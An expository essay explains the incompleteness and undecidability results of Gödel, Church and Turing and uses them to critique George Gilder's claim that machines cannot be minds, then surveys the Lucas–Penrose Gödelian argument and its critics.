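# George Gilder's use of Gödel, Turing and Church against machine minds

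## What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

George Gilder, born in 1939, is an American writer on economics and technology, a venture capitalist and a co-founder of the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle. In his short book *Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs* (2020), he argues that computers will change how people work but will never become minds. *Gilder* (2023), an article on the Discovery Institute's site Mind Matters, reports that he also thinks computers cannot be creative. He bases part of his argument on results that the logicians Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in the 1930s. *Gilder, George*, a review of the book by Investing by the Books, summarizes his conclusion as the claim that every system needs a programmer outside it, whom Gilder identifies with something Turing called an oracle. Whether the results support this conclusion depends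 on exactly what the three men proved.

### Formal systems and incompleteness

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to rest all of mathematics on a fixed set of axioms and to show that no contradiction could follow from them. He had in mind a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check every proof. A formal system can have infinitely many axioms, provided that a program can decide whether any given statement is one of them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has infinitely many because its principle of induction yields a separate axiom for each formula.

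A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Hilbert wanted both properties. Consistency matters more, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, which makes an inconsistent system complete but useless.

Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. In its modern form, which includes a 1936 improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language includes statements the system neither proves nor refutes.

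The theorem has three conditions, and it fails without any one of them:

- **A program can list the axioms.** Someone could take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. The result would be consistent and complete, but no program could list those axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it.
- **The system is consistent.** An inconsistent system proves everything and leaves nothing undecided.
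- **The system contains enough arithmetic.** Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. Alfred Tarski later did the same for Euclidean geometry and for the elementary arithmetic of the real numbers.

The theorem requires very little arithmetic. Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough. Logicians call this system Robinson arithmetic, or Q. The theorem also applies to a theory about something other than numbers if Q can be translated into it, as it can into the set theory most mathematicians rely on.

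To prove the theorem for a system F, Gödel constructed a statement of arithmetic now called the Gödel sentence of F, or G. He began by giving every formula a code number. Turing's 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* uses an easy-to-follow version of this method, which numbers the symbols and then uses those numbers as powers of successive primes. A string of three symbols numbered 3, 1 and 5 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵, or 75,000, and factoring 75,000 recovers the string. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code number too.

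Checking a proof is mechanical, and with these codes it becomes a calculation on numbers. There is thus a formula of arithmetic that holds of two numbers exactly when the one encodes a proof in F of the statement that the other encodes. From it Gödel obtained a formula, Prov(x), that is true when x is the code of a statement provable in F. He then found a way to construct a sentence G for which F itself proves the equivalence

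G ↔ not Prov(code of G).

People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advises caution with such paraphrases. G is a statement about whole numbers, and the equivalence guarantees only that its two sides are both true or both false, not that they mean the same thing.

Suppose now that F proves G. That proof has a code number, and F contains enough arithmetic to verify the calculation, so F also proves Prov(code of G). By the equivalence, F then proves the negation of G as well, and F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. But in that case no number encodes a proof of G, which is just what G amounts to, and G is true. (To show that F cannot refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Rosser's improvement was a different sentence for which consistency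 alone is enough.)

This argument shows that if F is consistent, then G is true and F does not prove it. The condition is necessary because an inconsistent F would prove every sentence, including G, and G would then be false. Anyone who asserts outright that G is true is therefore also asserting that F is consistent, and the theorem does not provide grounds for that. Supplying those grounds is the hardest task for J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who use Gödel sentences to argue that human minds are superior to machines.

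The second theorem comes from the same reasoning. One can write "F is consistent" as a formula of arithmetic, Con(F), and carry out the argument of the last two paragraphs inside F. So F proves the conditional "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. Hence no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic (here, somewhat more than Q) proves its own consistency.

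Both theorems concern proof *in F*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths that cannot be proved at all. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line. That system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and the same happens with each further addition, so no extension that remains a consistent formal system is complete. Whether consistency can be proved also depends on the system used. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic.

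### Two problems that no program can solve

Hilbert had also asked for a decision procedure for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the question, still known by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, of whether a mechanical method could determine if any given statement in this logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its terms. Truth tables provide such a method for the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not".

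Church proved in 1936 that no method can decide which statements of first-order logic are valid. Turing reached the same conclusion independently a few months later. In *On Computable Numbers*, he wrote that the problem "can have no solution" and acknowledged Church's recent paper. A later, shorter proof by Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson starts from the small system Q. An argument close to Gödel's shows that no program can decide which statements Q proves. Q has only seven axioms, so they can be joined with "and" into a single sentence A. Q then proves a statement B exactly when "if A, then B" is valid. A program that decided validity would therefore also decide what Q proves, which is impossible.

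A program can generate all the proofs of first-order logic one after another, so if a statement is valid, the program will eventually find a proof of it. If the statement is not valid, the search may run forever, and no program can recognize every such case.

Turing used a mathematical model of computation, the Turing machine. It follows a fixed, finite table of instructions, reading and writing symbols one square at a time on a paper tape, with as much tape and time as it needs. The best-known result about these machines is that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program ever stops on that input. This is called the halting problem, and the proof that no program can solve it takes only a few lines.

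1. Suppose there were a program H that, given any program p and input x, always printed the right answer: "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write a new program D. Given a program p, D runs H to find out what p does with its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H prints "stops" for this case, D loops. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

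Either way H is wrong about D, although H was supposed to be right about everything. So there is no H.

The theorem rules out any single program that is right in all cases. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to analyze, and programmers routinely prove that particular loops terminate. Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer.

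Strictly, the credit to Turing needs qualifying, because in his 1936 paper he asked whether a machine goes on printing digits forever (he called such a machine "circle-free"), and the name "halting problem" came later. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many textbook and popular statements that he did, and examines whether the 1936 paper supports them. The two problems are closely related, and the same method proves both undecidable. It assumes that some machine can decide the problem, then derives a contradiction by applying that machine to another machine built from it.

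Incompleteness also follows from the halting result. If a complete formal system for arithmetic proved only true statements, one could determine whether any program stops by listing the system's proofs until one showed either that the program stops or that it does not. Completeness guarantees that such a proof would appear. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. In *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who proved an incompleteness theorem of his own, calls Turing's approach "much deeper" than Gödel's because it made the idea of the computer explicit.

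### The Church–Turing thesis

Church and Turing proved that no Turing machine, or equivalent formal device, solves these problems. The conclusion that no method of any kind solves them also requires the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by a step-by-step method. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such a method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in finitely many steps, and without insight or ingenuity.

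Most logicians do not count the Church–Turing thesis as a theorem, because one of the two notions it equates is informal. People understood the phrase "step-by-step method" well enough before 1936, but nobody had defined it mathematically, and a proof can only connect defined terms. Turing wrote that all arguments for the thesis were bound to be "appeals to intuition".

The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is nevertheless very strong. Church's, Gödel's and Turing's definitions of calculability looked quite different, but all three turned out to describe the same functions, as did every later attempt at a definition. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory and accepted it only after he saw Turing's analysis. More recently, Saul Kripke, and separately Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich, have argued that the thesis can be proved from assumptions about what a calculation is. Hardly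 anyone in the dispute over the thesis's status doubts that it is true.

### Turing's oracle

The oracle appears in Turing's 1939 paper, which began from the endless sequence of ever stronger systems that Gödel's theorem makes possible. There he defined a class of problems he called number-theoretic. Each is to determine whether a simple calculable function equals zero for infinitely many whole numbers. The class is wide, and Turing showed that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of the prime numbers, can be put in this form.

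Turing then asked the reader to suppose that some unspecified means of solving all number-theoretic problems were available, "a kind of oracle as it were". He called a Turing machine with access to this oracle an o-machine. It follows its table of instructions as usual until it enters one special state, when a formula on its tape expresses a number-theoretic question. The machine then moves into one of two other states, depending on whether the correct answer is yes or no, and continues from there.

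Turing would say nothing more about the oracle's nature than that it "cannot be a machine". This follows from the oracle's definition, though it can sound like a hint about something beyond the mechanical world. Turing had just shown that asking whether a given machine is circle-free is always equivalent to a number-theoretic problem. The oracle solves every such problem, so it can determine whether any given machine is circle-free. His 1936 paper had proved that no machine can do this, so the oracle is not a machine. The argument does not require that an oracle exist, just as a number defined to be larger than every even number would not be even, although there is no such number.

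Turing introduced the oracle to prove that some problems remain unsolvable even with its help. His earlier argument, applied to o-machines, shows that no o-machine can solve the circle-freeness problem for o-machines. Mathematicians have since used oracles to compare unsolvable problems, asking which would become solvable if one had the answers to another. Calculemus, in *Alan Turing*, describes this use and a second reading, in which the oracle stands for the intuition by which a person sees that a Gödel sentence is true. Gilder's version, in which the oracle is the human mind outside the machine, belongs with the second.

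### The terms of the theorems

None of these results refers to minds or creativity, and they involve meaning only in that a statement about whole numbers is true or false. Turing came closest to discussing minds in his 1936 argument for his thesis, where he described a human clerk doing sums by rote and deliberately left out whatever else the clerk might be able to do.

The theorems are not about physical computers either. A real computer has a finite memory, so if left to itself, following a fixed program, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A sufficiently large second computer could in principle find out which. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy insists, the Church–Turing thesis does not limit what physical devices might do, since it concerns only what a person can calculate by rote. Logicians have described imaginary machines that would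 solve the halting problem, though nobody knows how to build one. For instance, a machine that performed each step in half the time of the step before would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Richard Kaye of the University of Birmingham warns that popular accounts often misstate the incompleteness theorems, and that misconceptions are especially common about their philosophical consequences. Rapaport (2022) defends the "yes" side of a planned debate in *Will AI Succeed?*. The paper accepts that a mathematical argument could in principle show that some part of human thinking is not computable, but finds that no such argument has been generally accepted, as the halting proof has. Such an argument would need at least one premise about people, for example that a mathematician can always tell whether a formal system is consistent, and no theorem of the 1930s proves such a premise.

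## Gilder's argument that every logical system needs a mind outside it

Gilder used Gödel against biologists rather than computer scientists in *Evolution and Me*, a 2006 essay for the conservative magazine *National Review*. The essay attacks Darwinian biology on the ground that the universe is a hierarchy in which each level uses and constrains the one below and cannot be reduced to it. His model is the computer. Nobody could learn what a computer is calculating by studying its silicon, because that depends on software, which people wrote. He argues that DNA likewise carries a message that its chemistry does not determine. He concludes that information ranks above matter, and mind above information, since "Wherever there is information, there is a preceding intelligence." He told *The Jerusalem Post* that "hierarchy points to a summit", and the essay notes that people have found it convenient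 to call the summit God.

Most of this is analogy, but Gilder writes that Gödel proved the "hierarchical hypothesis". He says Gödel showed in 1931 that "every logical system, including mathematics, is dependent on premises that it cannot prove". Gilder connects this to the physical world only by saying that the irreducibility of mathematical axioms "translates directly" into an irreducibility of physics.

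*Life After Google* (2018), a book predicting that blockchains will displace the large internet companies, applies the same argument to AI. Gilder summarized it in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018). He said Gödel proved that "any logical system whatsoever" depends on propositions it cannot prove, and that Turing machines are "dependent on oracles outside the machine to program them". He argued that AI needs an oracle too, so it remains a tool, and a thinking machine is impossible in principle. When the interviewer asked whether Gödel had proved that every human system of thought needs some reality outside itself, Gilder said that was correct.

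The longest quotations from the book are in David Gerard's hostile review, *Creationism on the Blockchain*. In one, Gilder writes that "All logical schemes are incomplete and depend on propositions that they cannot prove." In another, he says Silicon Valley assumes that automation will eventually leave nothing that people are needed for. He then lists six men who "disproved this assumption on the most fundamental level of mathematical logic itself": Charles Sanders Peirce, Gödel, Church, Turing, Emil Post and Gregory Chaitin. *Google Verses Gödel* (2018), an admiring blog post, quotes his conclusion that "machines based on mathematical logic cannot exhaust the human domain".

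*Gaming AI* (2020) condenses all this into a few pages. According to Investing by the Books, the outside programmer is Turing's oracle, as in the 2018 interview. The book adds an argument about meaning, taken from Peirce, an American philosopher who died in 1914.

### Königsberg, 1930

In a sentence that Gerard quotes, Gilder traces the computer age to a 1930 meeting in Königsberg between Gödel and John von Neumann, a Hungarian mathematician who later helped to design some of the first electronic computers. Gilder credits the meeting with the discovery that "determinist mathematics could not produce creative consciousness".

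The two men did meet in Königsberg (then in Germany, not Austria as Gilder told his interviewer), at a conference on the foundations of the exact sciences held from 5 to 7 September. On the last day Gödel, aged 24, announced that there are statements of arithmetic which the usual formal systems can neither prove nor refute. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Can the Continuum Hypothesis Be Solved?* notes that Hilbert gave his famous address in the same city the next day. Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* describes the address's central tenet as the claim that every mathematical problem is solvable. According to Mind Matters' *How Eccentric Mathematician Kurt Gödel Opened the World* (2021), only von Neumann saw at once what Gödel's result meant. Within weeks he had worked out independently that such a formal system cannot prove its own consistency, then learned that Gödel had already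 shown this.

Gerard is right that neither man showed anything about consciousness. Gilder has a stronger case when he says that Gödel anticipated software by turning formulas into numbers, since Turing's universal machine also depends on treating instructions as data. He has a weaker case for his claim, made to the Hoover Institution, that Gödel overthrew the dream of predicting the whole future from the past. Hilbert's program concerned proofs rather than forecasts, and incompleteness is compatible with strict determinism. A Turing machine is fully deterministic, and anyone can find out what it will be doing at its millionth step by running it that far, even though no general method determines whether any given machine will ever stop.

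### The argument in steps

Gilder does not number his premises. Put together from the three texts, they are roughly these:

1. Every logical system depends on propositions that it cannot prove.
2. A computer is a logical system.
3. So a computer depends on something that has to come from outside it.
4. What supplies it is a mind.
5. So no machine is a mind.

Gilder states this conclusion in an interview quoted by Econlib: "Machines can't be minds." However, he bases it there on information theory, which is a separate argument.

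### Axioms and unprovable truths

The first premise conflates the propositions a formal system depends on with those it cannot prove. A formal system depends on its axioms, but it can prove them. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so an axiom on its own is a one-line proof of itself.

Perhaps Gilder means that such a proof gives nobody a reason to believe the axiom, so the reason must come from outside the system. That is true, but Aristotle already argued that demonstration has to start from something undemonstrated. The claim does not depend on Gödel's work, and it applies to people as much as to machines. In *Evolution and Me*, Gilder himself writes that all who pursue truth reach a point "where they cannot prove their most crucial assumptions".

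Gödel sentences are unprovable in a consistent system, but the system does not depend on them. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) keeps the same proof whether or not anyone accepts PA's Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent even with the negation of that sentence added as an axiom.

Con(F), the statement that a system F is consistent, comes closest to what Gilder needs. Anyone who trusts F's theorems assumes Con(F), and F cannot prove it if F is consistent and has enough arithmetic. The user therefore relies on a statement that F cannot prove, but F's derivations do not depend on it. Nor would a proof of Con(F) inside F reassure a doubter, since an inconsistent F would prove Con(F) too.

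A system can need axioms without being incomplete. Presburger arithmetic, which lacks multiplication, rests on axioms and is complete. To settle a statement in it, one removes the phrases "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, "there is a y such that y + y = x" becomes "x is divisible by 2", which mentions only x. Eventually only claims about particular numbers remain, and a machine can check those.

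Tarski's theory of the real numbers works in the same way. In an example familiar from school, the statement that some real x satisfies ax² + bx + c = 0, where a is not zero, is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0, which does not contain x. The theory has multiplication as well as addition, but Gödel's theorem does not apply to it because no formula in its language picks out the whole numbers among the reals.

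So Gilder's claim about "any logical system whatsoever" is false. He could limit it to consistent formal systems with enough arithmetic, and this would weaken his argument little, since computers can handle whole-number arithmetic. His critic Gerard makes the same mistake when he writes that anyone who uses logic to build mathematical theorems must choose between incompleteness and contradiction, which Presburger arithmetic also refutes. One can often know which of the unproven statements are true, though Gerard says one cannot. Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain rapidly growing sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero, is unprovable in PA, but ordinary set theory proves it. *Gödel's Theorem*, a short online note, includes the qualification Gerard omits, that such statements are undecidable *within that system*. Gerard does warn his readers that the theorems apply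 only to very specific mathematical constructs, and his errors do not support Gilder's argument.

### Computers as logical systems

Church could help Gilder with the second premise, though he has no evident role in Gilder's list. His theorem about first-order logic sets a limit on machines, but it concerns missing decision methods, while Gilder's argument concerns missing premises. The Church–Turing thesis would help more. If a Turing machine can carry out every step-by-step method, a limit on Turing machines is a limit on all computer programs, whatever the hardware. That makes the second premise more general. It does not extend the limit to minds, because the thesis leaves open whether everything a mind does is a step-by-step method.

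Even so, a computer is not a formal system in the way PA is. A program that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system, but a chess program prints moves, and a chatbot prints sentences, some of them false and some inconsistent with each other. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems with a fixed set of axioms and exact rules of inference, so it does not limit what a chatbot can assert. A consistent formal system describing the chatbot's hardware would be incomplete if it included enough arithmetic. It could not settle questions such as whether certain programs ever stop, but this would not mean that there was a subject the chatbot could not discuss.

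Gerard quotes the logician Torkel Franzén making the similar point that the theorem does not apply to human thought, which has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference. This is a good reply to the claim that Gödel set limits to human thought. It bears less directly on Gilder, who argues that the limits apply to machines but not to the human mind.

In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Life After Google Quotes*, Gilder also says Turing showed that the limits of computers "stem from recursive self-reference", and that computer logic cannot escape the resulting loops. Turing's proofs do apply a machine to a description of a machine, but they do so to show that an all-purpose testing program cannot exist. They don't show that real computers get stuck in loops when they deal with themselves. Programmers routinely use a compiler, a program that translates programs into machine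 code, to translate its own source code.

### How far a program can supply its own axioms

The third step is that what a system lacks has to come from outside it. This is true of the system, but Gilder needs it to be true of the machine, and Gödel's own construction shows that the two are different. *AI Evolves the Turing Machine* quotes Turing's observation that Gödel, besides proving each system of logic incomplete, indicated how from a system L "a more complete system L′ may be obtained". The procedure is mechanical, so a machine can carry it out.

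Begin with PA. Given the program that lists PA's axioms, another program can write out the formula Con(PA), since the formula is built from the text of the first program. Adding it as an axiom gives a new system, and the program can then repeat the procedure:

- PA₀ = PA
- PA₁ = PA₀ + Con(PA₀)
- PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁)

and so on. PA₁ proves what PA could not, PA₂ proves the consistency of PA₁, and nobody has to intervene at any stage. However, as Encyclopedia.com's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, this process never catches up with Gödel. Nor does it help to take all the stages at once. A single program can list the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and the rest, so together they form one more formal system, PA_ω. It is incomplete like the others. The program can then add Con(PA_ω) and carry on.

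The labels for these later stages are ordinals, numbers that continue the count after an infinite sequence: ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, then ω + ω, and far beyond. To construct the system at any stage, a machine needs a program that describes the ordinal, because otherwise it cannot list the axioms accumulated so far. The first ordinal with no such description is the Church–Kleene ordinal, named after Church and his student Stephen Kleene, so mechanical extension of this kind cannot reach it. Any fixed rule that accepts only genuine descriptions will stop at some earlier stage, because no program can determine, for every candidate description, whether it really describes an ordinal. A looser rule will accept some descriptions that don't.

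A machine that keeps adding consistency statements can also make a consistent system inconsistent at the first step. Let T be PA together with the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is T, since PA does not prove Con(PA). But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and because T contains all of PA, it also proves that T is inconsistent. Adding Con(T) therefore produces a contradiction. Starting from PA is safe because its axioms are true of the whole numbers, which a person or machine has to know or assume before starting.

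### Turing on intuition

Gilder's best case for this argument comes from Turing's 1939 paper, which divides mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Mathematicians use intuition to make spontaneous judgments that don't result from conscious reasoning, and ingenuity to arrange those judgments into proofs. Turing observed that some people before Gödel had hoped to replace all the intuitive judgments of mathematics with a finite list of rules. He concluded that no formal logic could eliminate intuition entirely. In the systems he built on ordinals, every step is mechanical except recognizing that a given formula describes an ordinal, which he left to intuition.

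Turing also proved that for every true statement that all whole numbers have some property a calculation can check case by case, there is an extension of PA at stage ω + 1 that proves it. This doesn't get around Gödel's theorem, because the extension depends on a description of the ordinal that is correct only if the statement is true. The program that lists the earlier stages also checks the statement for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is designed to list the stages wrongly if it finds a counterexample. To be sure that this is the right extension, one must therefore already be sure of the statement one wanted to prove.

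A defender of Gilder could fairly say that Turing found a task in mathematics that no fixed set of rules can fully perform, and assigned it to human intuition. Two points weaken this argument. First, Turing said that intuitive judgments are often correct but not always. The theorems rule out a program that judges every candidate description correctly, but they allow one that is often right. If human intuition is also only often right, the theorems don't distinguish it from such a program. Second, Turing did not claim that no machine could have human intuition, and by 1950 he was the best-known advocate of the view that machines could think.

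### From an outside source to a mind

Gilder treats this intuition as the same thing as the oracle, and the oracle as the same thing as a programmer. Turing's paper discusses oracles and intuition in different places and does not equate them, and neither is a programmer. A programmer writes the machine's table of instructions before it starts. An oracle answers particular questions while the machine is running, and a machine with an oracle still needs a table of instructions. An ordinary Turing machine runs without an oracle. *The inspiration and creativity of actual intelligence vs. Running of algorithmic programs* (2024) gives the example of an oracle that a trading program could consult today for tomorrow's price of a stock, which the program's author could not supply.

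The human mind is also a poor candidate for Turing's oracle. By definition, the oracle correctly answers every question of a certain infinite class, and no person is known to have that power. Programmers supply something much more modest, a finite string of symbols. A machine that printed every finite string in order of length would eventually print every program. It would not identify which ones were worth running, but neither Gödel nor Turing proved that only a mind can do that. Gilder is right that people designed all existing computers, but no theorem shows that people must design them. A review of *Gaming AI* for the Independent Institute complains that the book makes creativity a required input to mechanical systems without explaining why computers could not provide it.

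Gilder tries to fill this gap with an argument from Peirce, who held that a symbol stands for an object only to an interpreter. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven't Created True Thinking Machines* illustrates this with a carton of eggs. The numeral 12 is not the eggs, and it means something about them only to someone who reads it that way. Gilder applies this to the board game Go, in which the AI system AlphaGo beat the best human players. Without an interpreter, he says, there are only black and white stones, and no winning or losing. This is a serious position in the philosophy of meaning, but Gödel's theorem does not support it. It also does not clearly distinguish brains from computers. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020), Gilder says that a complete map of the links in a worm's nervous system, a computer or a human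 brain would still not reveal the meaning of the messages. If a human brain can belong to an interpreter even though its map shows no meaning, then the lack of meaning in a computer's map is not evidence that the computer cannot belong to one.

The last step has the same weakness. Even if every machine depends on a mind outside it, this rules out machine minds only if no mind depends on anything outside itself, and Gilder does not believe that. In *Evolution and Me*, he says that DNA guides the making of a brain and that an intelligence came before the DNA. In *Life After Google*, as Gerard quotes it, a "higher consciousness" gives human creators the space in which to originate things. On this account, human minds have an outside source and are still minds. Gilder therefore needs another premise to exclude machines, which the book stipulates: "A machine by definition lacks consciousness."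 Gerard objects that this defines consciousness as whatever a machine cannot have. To get the conclusion from Gödel instead, Gilder would have to show that a human mind can do some reasoning that no machine can, as Lucas and Penrose tried to do.

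## Lucas and Penrose on truths a machine cannot prove

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas described a task at which, he argued, a human mind can beat any given machine: recognizing that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, starts from what a machine is. It has a definite number of initial assumptions and a definite number of kinds of operation. With enough paper, someone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, and a record of the machine's work would then be a formal proof. Lucas even allows the machine to make random choices, provided that it chooses only among valid steps. His argument then runs as follows:

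1. The statements a machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and is not that machine.
5. This holds for every such F, so the human mind is not a machine.

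Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent, a believer in mechanism, moves first by specifying a machine. Lucas replies with that machine's Gödel sentence. The opponent can then design a machine that proves this sentence, or one that keeps adding Gödel sentences to its axioms, but that is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas claims that no single machine can do everything he can, not that he can beat all machines at once.

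Lucas used Gödel's theorem even though the halting problem would have been easier to explain and applies more directly to machines. In a 2003 retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, he says he chose the theorem because it shows that a particular sentence is true as well as unprovable, and he thinks truth clearly bears on the nature of mind.

### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, defended a similar argument in two books, then added a new one in the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on soundness: a formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. Penrose (1996) restates the argument in a reply to his critics. Let F be a formal system containing every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use, and let "I am F" be short for the claim that F does contain them all. A mathematician could then reason like this:

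1. Suppose I am F. I trust my methods of proof, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On my supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ should be able to prove it.
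5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Lucas has to establish that the formal system F is consistent before he can assert its Gödel sentence. Penrose's mathematician infers that F is sound from the supposition "I am F" and trust in human proof, without ever examining F. Lucas hoped his conclusion would remove a threat to free will, while Penrose infers from his that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and that physics needs a new theory to describe them.

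### What Gilder would have to borrow

Gilder identifies no such task, and claims only that machines depend on something outside themselves. In *Life After Google* he credits six thinkers with refuting Silicon Valley's assumptions, and neither Lucas nor Penrose is among them. Nor are they on the blogger Rowland's list of Gilder's authorities, which names Gödel, Chaitin, Hubert Yockey, Turing and Claude Shannon. Neither list is a bibliography, so he may cite them elsewhere, but his argument does not use theirs.

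Gilder would need Lucas's third step, that a person can see the truth of a sentence the machine cannot prove. He comes closest in a remark quoted in *Google Verses Gödel*, that people who use their minds to deny the significance of consciousness "refute themselves". Here he accuses materialists of inconsistency, but he does not name a problem that people can solve and machines can't.

Even with that step, Gilder would not get everything he wants. Lucas accepted that engineers might build something from valves and relays so complex that nobody could predict it from its parts, and that it might answer its own Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builder "had created a mind", not a machine. Lucas therefore concluded that a mind cannot operate by fixed rules, but he did not rule out people building one, which is the point Gilder disputes with Silicon Valley.

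*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies fourteen objections to the possibility of conscious digital AI by whether they concern what a system computes, the algorithm it uses or its physical construction. It also grades each objection by how much it would rule out if correct. The Gödelian objection, which the paper attributes to Lucas and Penrose, concerns what a system computes and gets the highest grade because it would make digital consciousness impossible. The grade doesn't measure an objection's merits, about which the four authors disagree. The Gödelian objection also needs the premise that consciousness requires some ability no computer can have.

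Gilder's claim about dependence does not fit this category, because it does not identify anything that a machine fails to compute. His argument from Peirce, that symbols mean something only to an interpreter, is closer to another of the fourteen. Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes "and". If 5 volts stands for 0, the same circuit computes "or". Some philosophers conclude that what a computer represents depends on whoever uses its output. Campero and colleagues grade this as a serious difficulty for digital consciousness, but not an argument that it is impossible.

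### Putnam: who knows that F is consistent?

Others were already discussing the idea before Lucas's paper appeared, and in 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to what became Lucas's third step. F itself proves "if F is consistent, then G is true", so a person can do better than F only by knowing that F is consistent. Any F that captured a person's mathematical ability would be extremely complicated, and there is no general method for telling whether a complicated system is consistent.

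Lucas replies in *Satan stultified* (1968, reprinted 2003) that anyone who claims F is equivalent to him must grant the missing premise, that F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, and Lucas is not prepared to assert everything. He also suggests asking the opponent whether F proves G. If it does, F is inconsistent. If it does not, F does not prove everything, so F is consistent and G is true. Lucas concludes that he differs from F in either case.

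The trouble with this reply is that it gives Lucas information the machine does not have. If the machine were also given the premise that F is consistent, it could combine this with the conditional and infer G too. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the general point in "Minds, Machines, and Mathematics" (1995), a commentary on Penrose's book. A contradiction would arise only if F could establish its own consistency unaided, not if that information came from an outside source. Lucas can object that adding a premise makes the machine a different machine, but by the same standard, adding a premise to Lucas makes him a different reasoner from the one his opponent described.

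In 1967 Putnam put the objection another way, pointing out that "I can see that if F is consistent, G is true" does not imply "if F is consistent, I can see that G is true". Lucas answered that while he assumes F is consistent, he cannot deny that he sees G to be true. But at that point he sees only that G follows from his assumption, and F can derive that too.

### Benacerraf: a machine that cannot tell which machine it is

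The philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), reconstructed Lucas's argument in twenty steps to find out what the contradiction refutes. He found that it depends on three assumptions about a machine W and a person who proves only truths:

- The person can prove that W contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
- The person can prove that W proves nothing beyond what the person can prove.
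- W can prove everything the person can prove.

Lucas rejects the last assumption, which expresses mechanism, but Gödel's theorems show only that the three cannot all be true. A person could therefore be a machine with a program too complicated for that person to identify. Benacerraf also doubts that Lucas's game proves much. Even if Lucas could beat every machine that a human opponent managed to specify, there might be more complex machines that no human could specify.

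Lucas replies that it is empty to tell people they are machines without saying which. He also accuses Benacerraf of claiming that Lucas is some machine when, for each particular machine, there is an argument that he is not that one. But Lucas has such an argument only for machines whose consistency he can establish, and Benacerraf's point is that he may be unable to do this for the machine that he is. The logician Stewart Shapiro answers the charge of emptiness in a 2006 mailing list post, *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*. The theorem rules out a mathematical proof that a person is a particular machine, but the person could still have very good inductive evidence for it, such as a simulation of their brain that kept giving the same answers they did.

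Penrose tries to close this gap by arguing that human reasoning could not rest on rules whose validity people cannot see. Putnam's 1995 review, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, replies that the brain might run a program as long as the New York telephone book. Mathematicians could then know that every rule they consciously use is sound, yet be unable to understand the program well enough to see that it generates only sound rules. Penrose considers such an algorithm far-fetched, though not logically impossible, because it would have to handle mathematics beyond the reach of standard set theory, an ability that was of no use to our ancestors. He suggests that evolution instead favored a general, noncomputable capacity to understand. But a mechanist can equally say that evolution favored a general capacity to learn, which is computable.

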